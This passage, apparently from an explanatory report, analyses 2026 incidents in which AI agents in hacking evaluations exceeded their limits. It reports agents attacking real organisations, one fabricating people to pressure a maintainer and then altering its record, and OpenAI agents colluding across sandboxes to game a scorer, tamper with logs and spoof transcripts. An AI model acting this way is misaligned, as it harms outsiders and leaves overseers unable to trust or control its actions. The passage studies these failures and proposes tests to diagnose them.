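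Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and reports no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Only the newest model, a research model, stopped, but Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario with different clues, so the research model may have had clearer evidence. The company found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 in which Claude might have gained internet access. That is about one in 23,500, but the number of runs in which Claude actually had access may be much smaller.

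These models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. It ran the investigation itself and says METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, will review the evidence.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave its agents real internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

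AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge but had not told them to leave outsiders alone. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical account lists this among the possible contributing factors. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

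In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused. The agent had researched the maintainers and exchanged messages with them, so it had plenty of evidence that they were real. When somebody challenged it in public, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This suggests it expected people to object, but an agent that believed it was playing a game might also try to deceive the game's characters. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and calls the picture so far "mixed".

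One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to use. Later agents found and used the accounts. The ten runs are therefore not independent, because one agent's behaviour could make another's more likely.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) contained unsanctioned actions, as did one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how often commercial products take such actions, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it normally does to measure a model's capabilities. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. It has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI was investigating tests it had designed, and it too plans a review by METR.

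### The attack on Hugging Face

In a third incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

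About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). OpenAI meant them to stay isolated, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym problem. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

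This makes confusion about the environment a less likely explanation than in Anthropic's incidents, where an agent that mistook a real company for a fictional target may still have been doing the task as it understood it. An agent that already has a cheat and spends days making it pass has put the score ahead of the task. The clues that something was wrong were also clear enough that at least one agent identified another's use of a Hugging Face account as malicious and refused to join in.

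The investigators could not assume that the agents' records were accurate, because 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation was more independent than the other two, but it took place on OpenAI's premises and OpenAI could redact the report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

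### Confusion, score-seeking or disregard

The agents may have been confused by a badly configured test, they may have learned in training to pursue a high score, or they may have understood the limits and ignored them. More than one of these explanations could be true, because an agent's beliefs about its environment are separate from its target. An agent could want a high score and also be wrong about where it is. As with the flask robot at the white tray, its behaviour alone may fit several combinations of belief and target.

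Confusion best explains the behaviour of the research model, which stopped when it realised that its target was real. It explains Mythos 5's behaviour less well, because that model reached the correct conclusion and then argued itself out of it. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of disregard in Anthropic's account, especially in the two runs where it didn't explain away the real company. But Anthropic had not told it which systems were off limits, so the limit it ignored was one it should have inferred. The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence for score-seeking.

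Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls the conduct in AISI's tests "genie behavior". The name suggests granting a wish literally while sacrificing whatever the wisher forgot to mention. On this reading, the agents had much the same problem as the robot whose reward did not account for lava, and operators could prevent some incidents by specifying more of what they want. Anthropic likewise thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

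Testers could check this by repeating the challenges with one change at a time. In one version they would correct the false statement about internet access, and in another list the off-limits systems. If the attacks stopped in the first version, confusion would be the likely cause. If they stopped only in the second, the agents knew the systems were real but did not treat them as forbidden. Attacks that continued in both would point to disregard for the limits.

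To check for score-seeking, testers could instead set a problem where a cheat passes the scorer but leaves the work undone. This would separate the score from the task, as the CoinRun experimenters separated the coin from the wall. Even a clear result would not show how the agent acquired the habit. Investigators would need the training records to see whether earlier cheats had earned rewards.

For the first kind of test, nobody can responsibly let an agent attack a real company, so testers would have to use a sealed copy of the internet and tell the agent that it is real. If the agent attacked, they couldn't tell from the attack alone whether it had realized the target was fake or didn't care about harming a real company.
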